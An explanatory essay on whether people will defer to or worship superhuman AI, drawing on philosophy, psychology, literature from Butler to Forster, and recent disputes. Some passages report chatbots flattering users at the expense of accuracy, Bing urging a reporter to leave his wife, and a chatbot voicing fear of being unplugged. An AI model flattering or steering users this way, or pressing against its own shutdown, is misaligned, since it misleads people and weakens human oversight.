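# Will people worship or defer to superhuman machines? The arguments, the psychology and the historical comparisons

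## What does it mean to defer to a machine, or to worship it?

Deferring to a machine means accepting its judgement because it came from the machine, without weighing the reasons oneself. Worshipping one means treating it as sacred or as a higher being, through devotion, ritual or submission. Many writers have argued that people who meet a machine more capable than themselves will drift into deferring to it, and sometimes into worshipping it. The argument has become more pressing since people began consulting chatbots about their health, work and marriages.

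A machine counts as superhuman if it clearly outperforms the best people in a field, or in most fields. The most famous example so far is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof was roughly 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain them. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain a proof-checking program and its library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the next day. Anyone who builds on the theorem this winter is relying on an argument that software has checked but that is too long for a person to have read.

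Medicine is a less clear-cut case. In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works towards a diagnosis step by step. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that on 304 of the hardest cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while general physicians were right 22% of the time unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet search. The system beat the kind of doctor most people would see first, but specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases that hard, so the test doesn't show whether it beats the best doctors.

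### Five ways to take an answer

Suppose a woman named Anna asks a chatbot in a single evening how much fever medicine her son can have, whether she should divorce her husband, and what life is for. She types all three questions into the same box and gets a fluent answer to each, but she may not treat the answers the same way.

If she has already read the dose per kilogram on the packet and only wants the multiplication done, she is simply using the chatbot as a calculator. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, classify calculators, maps and clocks as "cognitive artifacts", things that help people do a mental task more reliably but have no expertise or responsibility of their own.

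A person relies on a machine's output when something depends on that output being right. If Anna measures out medicine using the chatbot's figure, she relies on that figure whatever she thinks of it. In *Trust in automation*, a standard review from 2004, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A parent at three in the morning may rely on a number she hardly trusts because the pharmacy is shut, and an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on.

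Anna defers to the chatbot when its answer replaces her own judgement. Suppose she remembers one spoonful from the last fever, and the chatbot's answer is two. She takes advice if she compares the two figures, checks the packet and decides, but she defers if she simply replaces her figure with the chatbot's. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, Baril describes a test for this that Zagzebski calls content-independence. Anna has deferred if she would have believed three spoonfuls had the chatbot given that answer. Philosophers call this replacement of a person's own reasons with an authority's view preemption.

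An epistemic authority is a source whose beliefs on a subject one has reason to adopt. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, borrows a definition from the philosopher Jäger that sets two conditions. The source must be much better placed to know about the subject at that time than the person asking, and the person must correctly believe that the source is able and prepared to help. A second-year medical student can therefore be an authority on fevers for someone with no medical training but not for the doctors on a hospital ward. Lange thinks some AI systems qualify, provided that authority depends on greater reliability and does not require the source to have beliefs or to mean anything by its words.

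Philosophers disagree about whether simple devices count as authorities. Zagzebski says thermometers and GPS devices do. Lack and colleagues say people do not usually treat such instruments that way, though they concede that many people grant epistemic authority to a calculator. For Anna, the label matters less than the range of questions on which she might defer. A thermometer can replace her judgement only about the temperature, but she can ask the chatbot anything, and it answers as confidently about her marriage as about the medicine. Lack and colleagues warn of a "fallacy of composition", in which users infer from a system's success at a narrow task that it is competent generally. Anna would commit this fallacy if she trusted a chatbot's advice about her husband because it had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

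Deference can be reasonable. Patients defer to doctors, and clients to lawyers and auditors, usually without following the reasons. Someone who never deferred would be worse informed and probably worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, also accepts that some deference is reasonable, and cites children who follow their parents' guidance. Its concern is that deference may lead to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really the person's own, or to actions at odds with what the person values. The main danger in the medicine example is a false belief, but in the divorce example Anna could go wrong in all three ways at once. Even if she got every fact about her marriage right, she might still end up living by somebody else's idea of a good marriage.

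Obedience concerns action, and the political philosopher Robert Paul Wolff described it as "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to do something. Epistemic authority is of the first kind, and the entry's example is a doctor's diagnosis. A legislature that sets a speed limit claims practical authority, and drivers are supposed to keep to the limit even if they find 55 miles an hour absurdly slow.

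If a chatbot tells Anna to leave her husband and she packs a suitcase, she may be deferring to it or obeying it. If the answer has persuaded her that the marriage is over, she has deferred to the chatbot about the state of her marriage and acted on that conclusion. She is obeying only if she still thinks the marriage could work and packs because the chatbot told her to. Whether a chatbot has any right to direct her is a separate question. The encyclopedia distinguishes the authority a state ought to have from *de facto* authority, which a state has when people generally obey it because many of them regard it as legitimate. A machine could acquire *de facto* authority without deserving it, and forecasts that people will obey machines are about this kind of authority.

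Something like Anna's obedience appears in real conversations. Sharma and colleagues call it authority projection, in which a user treats an AI system as a superior whose guidance is definitive. Some users in their data asked permission for basic decisions, wrote "you know better than me" and addressed Claude as "Master", "owner" or "guru". Only "guru" has much to do with religion. The category describes submission, and a person can submit to a partner or an employer without considering them sacred.

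Reverence shows in how Anna treats the chatbot itself. She might find its answers about the meaning of life interesting, or even adopt them all, and still regard it as a clever program. She reveres it if she comes back at the same hour every night to ask again, reads the replies as revelation, and feels that doubting them would be a sort of sacrilege. A person can revere something without obeying it, or obey it without revering it. Believers break the commandments of gods they adore, and drivers obey traffic wardens without adoring them.

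Anna can do any of this without believing that there is somebody inside the phone, though believing it helps. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities such as thought, feeling or intention to something that is not human. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary grammar may encourage it, because a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" treats the program as a speaker. They distinguish anthropomorphism from animism, the attribution of life or spirit to things, because people can hold a river or a mountain sacred without thinking it has a human psychology. So people could worship a machine even if it seemed quite alien to them.

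Seeing a mind in the machine doesn't explain deference by itself either. Lack and colleagues call anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver". They argue that everyone agrees other people have minds, yet most people are the wrong ones to ask about a dosage. Having a mind makes something the kind of thing a person could defer to, but people defer to it because they believe it knows better.

### When trust fits the machine

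If deference is sometimes sensible, we need a way to tell when it is excessive. Engineers use trust calibration, the match between how far a person trusts a source and how reliable that source is on the task at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. Their examples involve machines far simpler than a chatbot. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed an Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

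Over-reliance is the behaviour that goes with overtrust. It means following a machine's output when it is wrong and one could have done better. If Anna follows the chatbot's advice and the dose is wrong, but she had no better source within reach, she has been unlucky, and it would be unfair to say she over-relied.

Lee and See also require specificity, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole of it. This requirement is hard to meet with a chatbot. In an example from Lack and colleagues, people learn how far to trust a washing machine's predicted finishing time by noticing how often it is right. Anna gets some feedback like this about the medicine but very little about the divorce, because she will never see how the other choice would have gone.

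The notion of calibration doesn't apply when Anna asks a chatbot about the meaning of life. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual experiment, which varies how trustworthy a tool is and measures how much people then rely on it. That requires a right answer to score against. Nobody can give a percentage for how often a chatbot is right about what life is for, so nobody can show that Anna trusts it 20% too much. If something is wrong with taking one's purpose in life from a machine, it has to be wrong for another reason, for instance that a person's values ought to be her own.

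### Flattery

Chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, and this complicates the picture of a superior handing down judgements. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and on examples of good answers, then adjust it to produce more of the answers that score well. The score partly reflects whether people liked the answer, and people often like hearing that they are right. A model can therefore learn the rule that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sums up as "agreement is good".

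OpenAI ran into this with ChatGPT in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, describes an update that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company thinks probably made the problem worse. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

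Approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. Before any training on preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it, and the preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models are small, and OpenAI's problem involved live feedback from a mass product, so both findings can be true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also weakens the case for blaming users. It reports that the answers people prefer are somewhat more validating on average, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

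The danger for Anna comes from combining sycophancy with deference. Suppose she half wants to leave her husband and her question shows it. A sycophantic answer agrees with that leaning, and she takes it as the verdict of something that knows better, though it is mostly her own view.

### Three claims of different strength

"People will worship machines" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

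The most modest claim is that some individuals will revere machines. A few well-documented cases would prove it, even if they were not typical. The claim is easy to believe because so many people use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for the harms they tracked in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users when they wrote, so even a much rarer habit would involve a great many people.

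A stronger claim is that most people will over-defer to machines. Testing it requires evidence of how often people follow wrong answers that they could have caught, and whether they do so more with a machine than with a human adviser. Counting users is not enough, because people who follow correct answers are not over-deferring.

The strongest claim is that whole societies, through their courts, ministries and firms, will hand over their judgement to machines. This could happen without anyone worshipping or admiring the machines. Sharma and colleagues cite an argument by Kulveit and co-authors that competition will push people out of important roles in the economy and in culture, and that their influence over those systems will shrink as a result. The claim about societies could also be false while the claim about individuals is true, if millions of people defer in private but the law still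 leaves decisions to officials.

People who make these claims draw on psychology, history and commercial incentives. The psychological evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to machines that seem to think and to sources that seem to know more than they do. Historically, people have consulted oracles, deified their rulers, taken strangers for gods and followed leaders whom they credited with extraordinary gifts. On the commercial side, Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to gain from the extra engagement that a flattering model brings, while the risks fall mostly on its users.

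## Who has argued that people would worship or obey machines, and how has the argument changed?

The prediction that people will look up to machines is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had been reading Darwin and later became a novelist. He argued that machines evolve much as animals do, except that people do the selecting by keeping the machines that serve them best. In his example, the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines were improving far faster than any animal, so Butler concluded that people were building their own successors.

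Butler expected people to admire the machines that would succeed them. The machines would surpass us in power and self-control, since they would feel no jealousy, greed or guilt, and we would see them as models of what a good and wise man should be. We would live with them as horses and dogs live with us. Butler thought we would probably be better off that way, because the machines would still need people to feed and repair them and so would treat us kindly.

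The letter is partly a joke, so it is hard to class as a warning or a hope. Butler ends by demanding that people destroy every machine at once. If this is impossible, he says, that only proves we are already slaves and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". But people can depend on something completely without obeying it. By Butler's reasoning, wheat would rule us too, since nobody could give it up and farmers spend their lives tending it.

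Butler rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865 and returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). It describes a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery after a scholar convinced them that machines would otherwise come to rule. Butler also included the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs of the human body, so a man has no more reason to fear his spade than his arm.

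### Worship without a mind to admire

In *The Machine Stops* (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster imagined people worshipping a machine that has no character, whereas Butler's machines earn respect by theirs. Forster's people live in underground cells, where the Machine brings them food, air and conversation, and each owns a copy of its manual, the Book of the Machine. After some years they begin to admit that handling the Book gives them peace, that they enjoy reciting numbers from it, and that touching a button can send them into ecstasy. New editions of the manual open with a hymn. One line, "in it we have our being", adapts what Saint Paul told the Athenians about God.

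The worshippers avoid the word "religion" and still hold, in theory, that the Machine is a human tool. In practice, each prays to the part that impresses them most, such as the video screens or the lifts, and asks it to intercede with the whole Machine. Anyone who rejects the minimum creed, "undenominational Mechanism", risks Homelessness, which means death.

Forster attributes worship of the Machine to dependence combined with ignorance. Each year people know their own duties to the Machine better and their neighbours' duties less, until nobody understands the whole. Educated people have also stopped looking at things for themselves, and a popular lecturer advises his audience to get their ideas second-hand or, if possible, tenth-hand. Forster says outright that the ruling committee announced the new faith but did not cause it.

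Forster's story is a vivid warning, but dependence on a poorly understood machine looks too weak a cause to produce worship by itself. Most people today depend on power grids and payment networks that no single person fully understands, but they don't worship these systems, and they complain when the systems fail. Forster was more convincing about people who no longer check anything at first hand, which can happen without religion.

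### Servants, scapegoats and judges

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he used the phrase "gadget worshiper" for an engineer or manager who is impatient with people because they are slow and unpredictable. Wiener's gadget worshiper surrounds himself with meek subordinates and worships the machine as a perfect servant, because it works fast, never objects and needs no consideration.

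Wiener suspected a second motive, the wish to shift responsibility for a terrible decision elsewhere, though he admitted that it was hard to establish in any particular case. Castaways draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and some of the rifles in a firing squad hold blanks. A machine serves the same purpose if its user cannot fully understand it but presumes that it is objective. Wiener expected the official who launched the next atomic war to ease his conscience this way, and he believed that the United States and the Soviet Union might already be toying with the idea of letting machines decide when to launch it.

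This is a good account of how someone could obey a machine without revering it or even thinking it especially accurate, since an officer who wants to avoid blame needs only a printout to point to. Wiener thought the danger was that a machine pursues exactly the goal its users give it. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic charm for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident.

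He had little patience with people who saw only blasphemy in any mechanical aid to thought. He advised giving computers the work that suits them and keeping the rest for people. He based this division partly on ability, because he thought the brain could work with the vague ideas that go into poems, novels and paintings, while the computers of his day would have to reject them as formless. He also wanted doctors to finish their own diagnoses, with machines only helping. Chatbots now write poems on request, and Microsoft's MAI-DxO has beaten general physicians on very hard cases. If people keep only the work that machines do badly, they will have less of it each year.

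Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and was disturbed by how much its users confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can, such as the work of judges and psychotherapists. A computer can decide, in the sense of calculating an answer, but he thought that choosing takes judgement, and that judgement comes from having lived a human life. He feared that people would hand such choices over anyway, because they had learned to describe all thinking as calculation and so had no reason left to refuse.

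Weizenbaum's objection has an advantage over Wiener's because it does not weaken as machines improve. It also has a drawback that he did not have to face in 1976. If a machine ever convicted fewer innocent people than human judges do, keeping human judges on principle would mean that more innocent people would be convicted, and some defendants would surely prefer the machine.

By the time Hugo de Garis published *The Artilect War* in 2005, some of those predicting that people would worship or obey machines were looking forward to it. De Garis, an AI researcher, forecast that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects with godlike powers. Those he called Cosmists would build them as a religious duty, because they would see artilects as the next step in the evolution of the universe. Those he called Terrans would fight to stop them, for fear that artilects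 would exterminate humanity. He expected the war to kill billions, but he was drawn to the Cosmist side himself.

Nothing like this war is in sight, but de Garis noticed what Butler and Forster had missed, that people can revere a machine that does not exist yet. The engineer Anthony Levandowski registered a church, Way of the Future, to worship a "Godhead" based on AI. He was already explaining it to *Wired* in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, as Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

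### McArthur's argument

When chatbots arrived, the question became one about products that anyone could try. In a February 2023 conversation with the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose, Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote that it wanted to be alive, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The next month McArthur (2023), of the University of Manitoba, predicted in *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion* that religions devoted to AI would appear very soon.

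1. Chatbots have "apparent consciousness". They can affect people powerfully whether or not they are conscious, and some people already believe that they are. Google fired its engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 after he claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient.
2. Chatbots also have five features that people associate with gods and prophets:
   - They seem more intelligent than most humans, and their knowledge appears limitless.
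   - They create poetry, music and art almost instantly.
   - They feel no pain, hunger or sexual desire.
   - They willingly guide people who bring them personal or existential questions, and seem to care about each one.
   - They are immortal.
3. These features inspire awe, and awe lies at the foundation of much religious experience.
4. Some people will therefore come to see AI as a higher being that deserves worship.
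5. Chatbots can supply the religion as well as the god. They have learned from religious texts as well as love stories, so one might ask for followers as Bing asked for love. Users will put theological questions to them, share the answers and assemble holy texts.
6. The following could be large. If a billion people use chatbots and 0.05% of them find AI worthy of worship, that makes 500,000 people, about as many as follow Scientology.

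McArthur says there are two pathways to AI religion but numbers only the first, which runs from perceived intelligence to worship in steps 1 to 4. The fifth step is the most likely candidate for the second. He also mentions a looser faith in AI in general, something like the reverence some people feel for nature.

Developers could train their chatbots to refuse religious questions, but he doubts that this would work. When he asked ChatGPT about theology, it replied that it had no beliefs, but it wrote a play about a prophet with a new theology when he asked for one. He also expects that if enough people want a chatbot that answers such questions, some company will sell one.

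Unlike Forster, McArthur is mostly hopeful. He thinks AI religions could give people meaning and community, and that their followers should have the same legal rights as other believers. He expects no priests, many rival doctrines and a lot of online argument, because everyone could talk to the deity directly.

### From awe to worship

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which McArthur calls inevitable because awe underlies much religious experience. But even if most worship begins in awe, people may usually feel awe without going on to worship, as when they watch an eclipse.

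Awe at something powerful can turn into fear or curiosity as easily as devotion. Derek Thompson of *The Atlantic*, whom he cites as evidence, read a story that ChatGPT had written by Kurt Vonnegut's rules for fiction, and wrote that anyone who felt no awe at it might be turning into a robot. Thompson's newsletter was headed "The AI Disaster Scenario". Butler reported feeling "almost awestruck" at the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of his day, and ended the same letter by proposing to smash every machine on earth. Awe probably also fades as people get used to using a machine for everyday tasks.

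Thinking that a chatbot has a mind is also different from thinking that it is a higher being. In a thread about whether Bing's pain was fake, one user whom McArthur cites insisted that the chatbot was far more self-aware than a dog, and felt sorry for it. People often pity a mind that is suffering, and pity is hard to reconcile with worship. High intelligence isn't enough to inspire worship either, since people don't worship chess champions.

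Several of the listed features also do little on their own to make something seem godlike, since a search engine can answer almost anything and a statue never gets hungry. Immortality is doubtful, because companies withdraw and alter their models. McArthur himself describes how the makers of the chatbot Replika suddenly stopped it from talking explicitly about sex. Its users were distraught, having lost something like a lover. A god would be fragile if a company could change its personality overnight. The fourth feature seems the most important, because no idol or search engine has ever answered each worshipper by name, at any hour, about his own troubles.

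McArthur's figure of a billion users has held up well, since ChatGPT alone has most of that number. The 0.05% is only a supposition. At a tenth of that rate, the total falls from 500,000 to 50,000, and he offers no measurement to show which rate is right. He also compares the total with the number of believers in QAnon, the conspiracy movement. A poll classed 14% of Americans, or about 47 million people, as believers, but they had agreed with three statements, which takes much less commitment than worship.

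What remains still supports the fourth step, which, read strictly, is only the claim that some individuals will revere machines. McArthur was also writing about the chatbots of 2023. He expects that a truly superintelligent and conscious machine would bring a massive upsurge in worship, but he considers that case too uncertain to discuss.

### The charge of idolatry

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI issued by two Vatican offices and approved by Pope Francis, describes people who turn to AI for meaning as society drifts away from God. It calls putting an artefact in God's place idolatry. McArthur expects people to seek meaning from machines for much the same reason, as he thinks the decline of established religions leaves room for a new one, but he sees no ground for calling that meaning less valid.

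The note argues that AI may prove more seductive than the idols mocked in Psalm 115, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or at least gives the illusion of speaking. It also points to a passage in the Book of Revelation in which the image of a beast is given the power to speak and those who refuse to worship it are killed. Dissenters in Forster's story face a similar fate.

The Vatican then argues that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity. People designed the machine, wrote the material it learned from and keep it running, so it is "a pale reflection of humanity", and those who bow to it become slaves of their own work. The phrase is harder to defend when a machine outdoes the people who made it. But the note also quotes the Book of Wisdom, which holds that a craftsman is better than the idol he makes because he has life and it never has, and by that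 reasoning even a superhuman machine would be unfit for worship.

This makes the religious critique as durable as Weizenbaum's, but it also limits whom the critique can persuade, because someone who doesn't share the theology has little reason to accept that only God can satisfy the longing for meaning. Near its end, the note makes a point that more people could accept, quoting the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of people to transfer their responsibility to a machine. Wiener had made nearly the same complaint in his attack on gadget worshippers, though he professed no such theology.

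Pope Leo XIV has since addressed the subject in an encyclical, a formal papal letter that carries more weight than a note from Church offices. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns the protection of the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the treatment of workers in the industrial age. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as a social upheaval on the scale of industrialization, with idolatry as only one part of the trouble.

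### The dispute of autumn 2026

From late 2025, while the Vatican was working on its response, the AI company Anthropic sought out dozens of religious scholars from several faiths for private meetings. Many of them signed non-disclosure agreements. Elizabeth Dias of the *New York Times* interviewed 20 people who had taken part in the company's efforts, and her account also appeared in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026).

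Anthropic wanted to use the meetings to learn how to apply centuries of moral thought to its models and to raise the possibility that the models might be conscious. Christopher Olah, the co-founder who led the effort, was in a hurry. He had been telling people privately that AI might be able to help make biological weapons within 12 to 18 months. He reasoned that the world would be safer if the models themselves could be brought to choose good over evil.

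Rabbi Mois Navon, a former computer engineer who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, sat next to Olah at a dinner in April. He came to think that Olah's team treated Claude as a conscious being with a moral status like a person's. That was one guest's impression, and the confidentiality agreements make it hard for outsiders to check. But Dias found that many guests who arrived sceptical left willing to take the question of consciousness seriously, and that a few left convinced.

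Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, objected within days. On 3 October he wrote that he was very uncomfortable with people who "ascribe religious force or a surrender of human judgment to AI models", and called this "a real safety issue". Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, reads the post as a criticism of Anthropic, which Altman did not name. Jon Barron, a scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that some fellow researchers kept trying to raise the moral standing of software. He wanted the field to concentrate on helping humans.

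Altman's post was too short to spell out the reasoning, but it is probably that people who treat a model's answers as sacred will not check them. They may also resist anyone who tries to correct the model or switch it off. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a commercial reason to make Anthropic's interest in Claude look strange, though that doesn't make the worry wrong.

It fits the meetings badly, because Anthropic was asking religious scholars to help teach the model, so people were giving moral instruction to the machine. Olah even considered whether models might practise something like Catholic confession, admitting their mistakes and changing their later behaviour. Confession would put the model in the position of a sinner, whom people don't worship.

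Altman's phrase treats concern for a machine and submission to it as one attitude, though the two have little to do with each other. Someone who thinks that Claude might suffer has a reason not to hurt it. Parents feel that kind of concern for a baby, and owners for a dog, without taking it as a reason to do what the baby or the dog wants. People can also submit to a machine without being concerned for it. Wiener's official lets a machine choose the moment for war without wondering whether it has feelings, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for deferring to a superintelligence rests on how much it would know.

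The two can still overlap in practice. If engineers believe that a model has the moral status of a person, they may hesitate to retrain it or shut it down even when they think its judgement is bad. Humans would then have less control over the model, even though nobody had obeyed it. Altman is right to call that a safety problem, whether or not "religious" is the right word for it. Users face a subtler risk. Anthropic's guests included an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, as well as rabbis and other scholars. If Anna learns that such people helped to shape Claude's morals, she may give its opinion of her marriage as much weight as she would give theirs.

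## Why do people see a mind, or something higher, in a machine?

Someone who takes Claude's moral advice seriously because religious scholars helped to shape it has a reason, but people have credited machines with understanding on much thinner grounds. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. It found the most important keyword in a sentence, split the sentence around it, swapped "I" for "you" and "my" for "your", and put the pieces into a stock reply. Someone who typed that she was unhappy might be asked how long she had been unhappy, although the program contained no information about unhappiness or anything else. When ELIZA found no keyword, it asked the user to go on or returned to something she had typed earlier.

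Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can appear to know nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats," she assumes he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, so most of the intelligence they saw in it came from their own interpretation of its replies.

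Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his conversation program, ELIZA, for months and knew what it was. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording people's sessions, they accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. Weizenbaum told these stories in *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as the beginning of automatic therapy. Researchers now call it the "ELIZA effect" when people read more understanding into a program than its workings justify.

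These are anecdotes, and Weizenbaum did not count how many users were indifferent. The secretary's request suggests that knowing how a program works won't necessarily stop someone from confiding in it. It doesn't prove that she saw a mind in the machine, since people also want privacy when they write a diary.

ELIZA was probably so effective, despite being a simple program, because it used language. Freire and colleagues point out that Descartes thought the ability to answer sensibly in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that until recently only people had it. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They also discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that ELIZA's illusion of a mind soon breaks down if the user keeps typing, whereas a modern chatbot can sustain it.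 Blake Lemoine, the engineer whom Google fired in 2022, had been testing a chatbot far more fluent than ELIZA. Dorobantu (2024), in *Could Robots Become Religious?*, reports that it mentioned God, expressed a fear of being unplugged and called itself a "spiritual person", which helped convince Lemoine that he was talking to somebody. A program that has learned from human writing can produce such sentences whether or not it feels anything, so they are weak evidence of a mind.

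### Knowledge, prediction and company

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain when people anthropomorphise. The first is the knowledge that comes to mind most easily. People know from the inside what it is like to be human but not what it is like to be a computer, so they first explain a computer's behaviour by human thoughts and feelings. The second is the desire to predict what things will do, and guessing at a thing's goals is a quick way to do that. The third is the desire for company. People who lack it among humans may look for it elsewhere.

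Experiments support the two motives. Waytz and co-authors reported in 2010 that people whose computers often malfunctioned were more inclined to say that the computers had beliefs and desires. People also saw more of a mind in gadgets that the researchers described as unpredictable. To test the wish for company, Epley and co-authors gave volunteers a sham personality test in a 2008 study and told some of them that they would probably end up alone. Those volunteers then professed stronger belief in ghosts, angels and God than volunteers who were told they would have many friends.

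The theory explains why Anna might feel, at midnight in a quiet house, that the chatbot is someone. It explains less well why she would think it superior to her. A computer that crashes before a deadline may seem to have a will of its own, but its owner gets angry at it and doesn't look up to it. Loneliness could lead Anna to treat the chatbot as a friend, but the volunteers who expected to be alone also expressed slightly stronger belief in God, so the wish for company can apparently extend to higher beings.

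### Mistaking the wind for a predator

Some scholars of religion think that people are too quick to see agents, meaning things that act on purpose. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that evolution favoured this bias because missing a real predator can be fatal, while mistaking a windblown bush for one wastes only a moment. The psychologist Justin Barrett built on Guthrie's idea and called the mechanism a "hyperactive agency detection device". On this account, people came to believe in gods and spirits partly because they sensed agents that weren't there.

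People readily see agents. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and all but one described it as a story about living beings. Freire and colleagues report that viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, among other things. But Heider and Simmel had animated the shapes to move like people, so the students weren't seeing agents in random noise.

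The evidence for the more ambitious claim is weak. If the bias evolved to protect people from predators, frightened people should see more agents that aren't there. Maij, van Schie and van Elk tested this in a series of experiments published in 2019, and threat did not reliably have that effect. Expectation seems to matter more. In another 2019 study, Andersen and co-authors sent volunteers into a virtual forest to look for other beings, and told some of them they were very likely to meet one. Those volunteers reported more false sightings than volunteers who expected the forest to be empty. This suggests that people who grew up with films about thinking computers may find minds in computers partly because they expect to.

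A false alarm also differs from a lasting belief. Someone who mistakes a bush for a lion looks again and sees a bush. Checking a chatbot again helps less, because it answers the second question as fluently as the first.

Software that never talks can produce a similar uncertainty when people cannot see how it works. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) collected 181 tweets from 2014 to 2019 containing that phrase. The most popular quoted a driver for the taxi app Lyft: "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm". Drivers cannot see how the app assigns jobs, and Singler suggests that this may strengthen their sense, when they are lucky, that the algorithm has agency. Many of the tweets were jokes, and 181 in five years is very few, so they show little more than that some people readily use religious language about algorithms.

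### Minds that plan and minds that feel

In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey of how people tell one kind of mind from another. Respondents completed 2,399 surveys, each comparing 13 characters two at a time on a single capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. The answers fell along two dimensions. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and other feelings, while agency covers self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents rated adult humans high on both, a baby high on experience but low on agency, and God high on agency but close to zero on experience. They rated Kismet in the middle on agency and close to zero on experience.

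A chatbot that seems brilliant and unfeeling would therefore be fairly close to God on this map. This partly supports McArthur, who listed freedom from pain, hunger and desire among the godlike features of chatbots. But a bank also belongs in that part of the map, because it makes plans and feels no pain, and people don't pray to banks.

The two dimensions are also linked to different moral attitudes. Respondents minded harming a character more when they saw more experience in it, and were more willing to punish one when they saw more agency in it. People's concern for a machine probably depends on how much they think it can feel. Sam Altman's October post did not distinguish this concern from submission to the machine.

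Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska compared machines with gods more directly in *God-like robots* (2020). They asked people about their positive and negative attitudes towards AI, robots, divine beings, humans and natural objects. The ratings of AI, robots and divine beings clustered together, while humans were grouped with natural objects. A second experiment, using a word-recognition task, suggested a similar overlap in associations that people don't consciously report. The result is odd and suggestive, but it doesn't show that people revere machines, since people can also feel both hope and fear about nuclear power without revering it.

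Culture affects which human qualities people see in robots. Freire and colleagues describe another study by Spatola and co-authors, who showed people scenes of humans with robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. East Asian participants who believed more strongly in spirits in things were more willing to credit robots with thought, but not with emotion. Among Western participants, the same sort of belief was associated with crediting robots with emotion, but not with thought.

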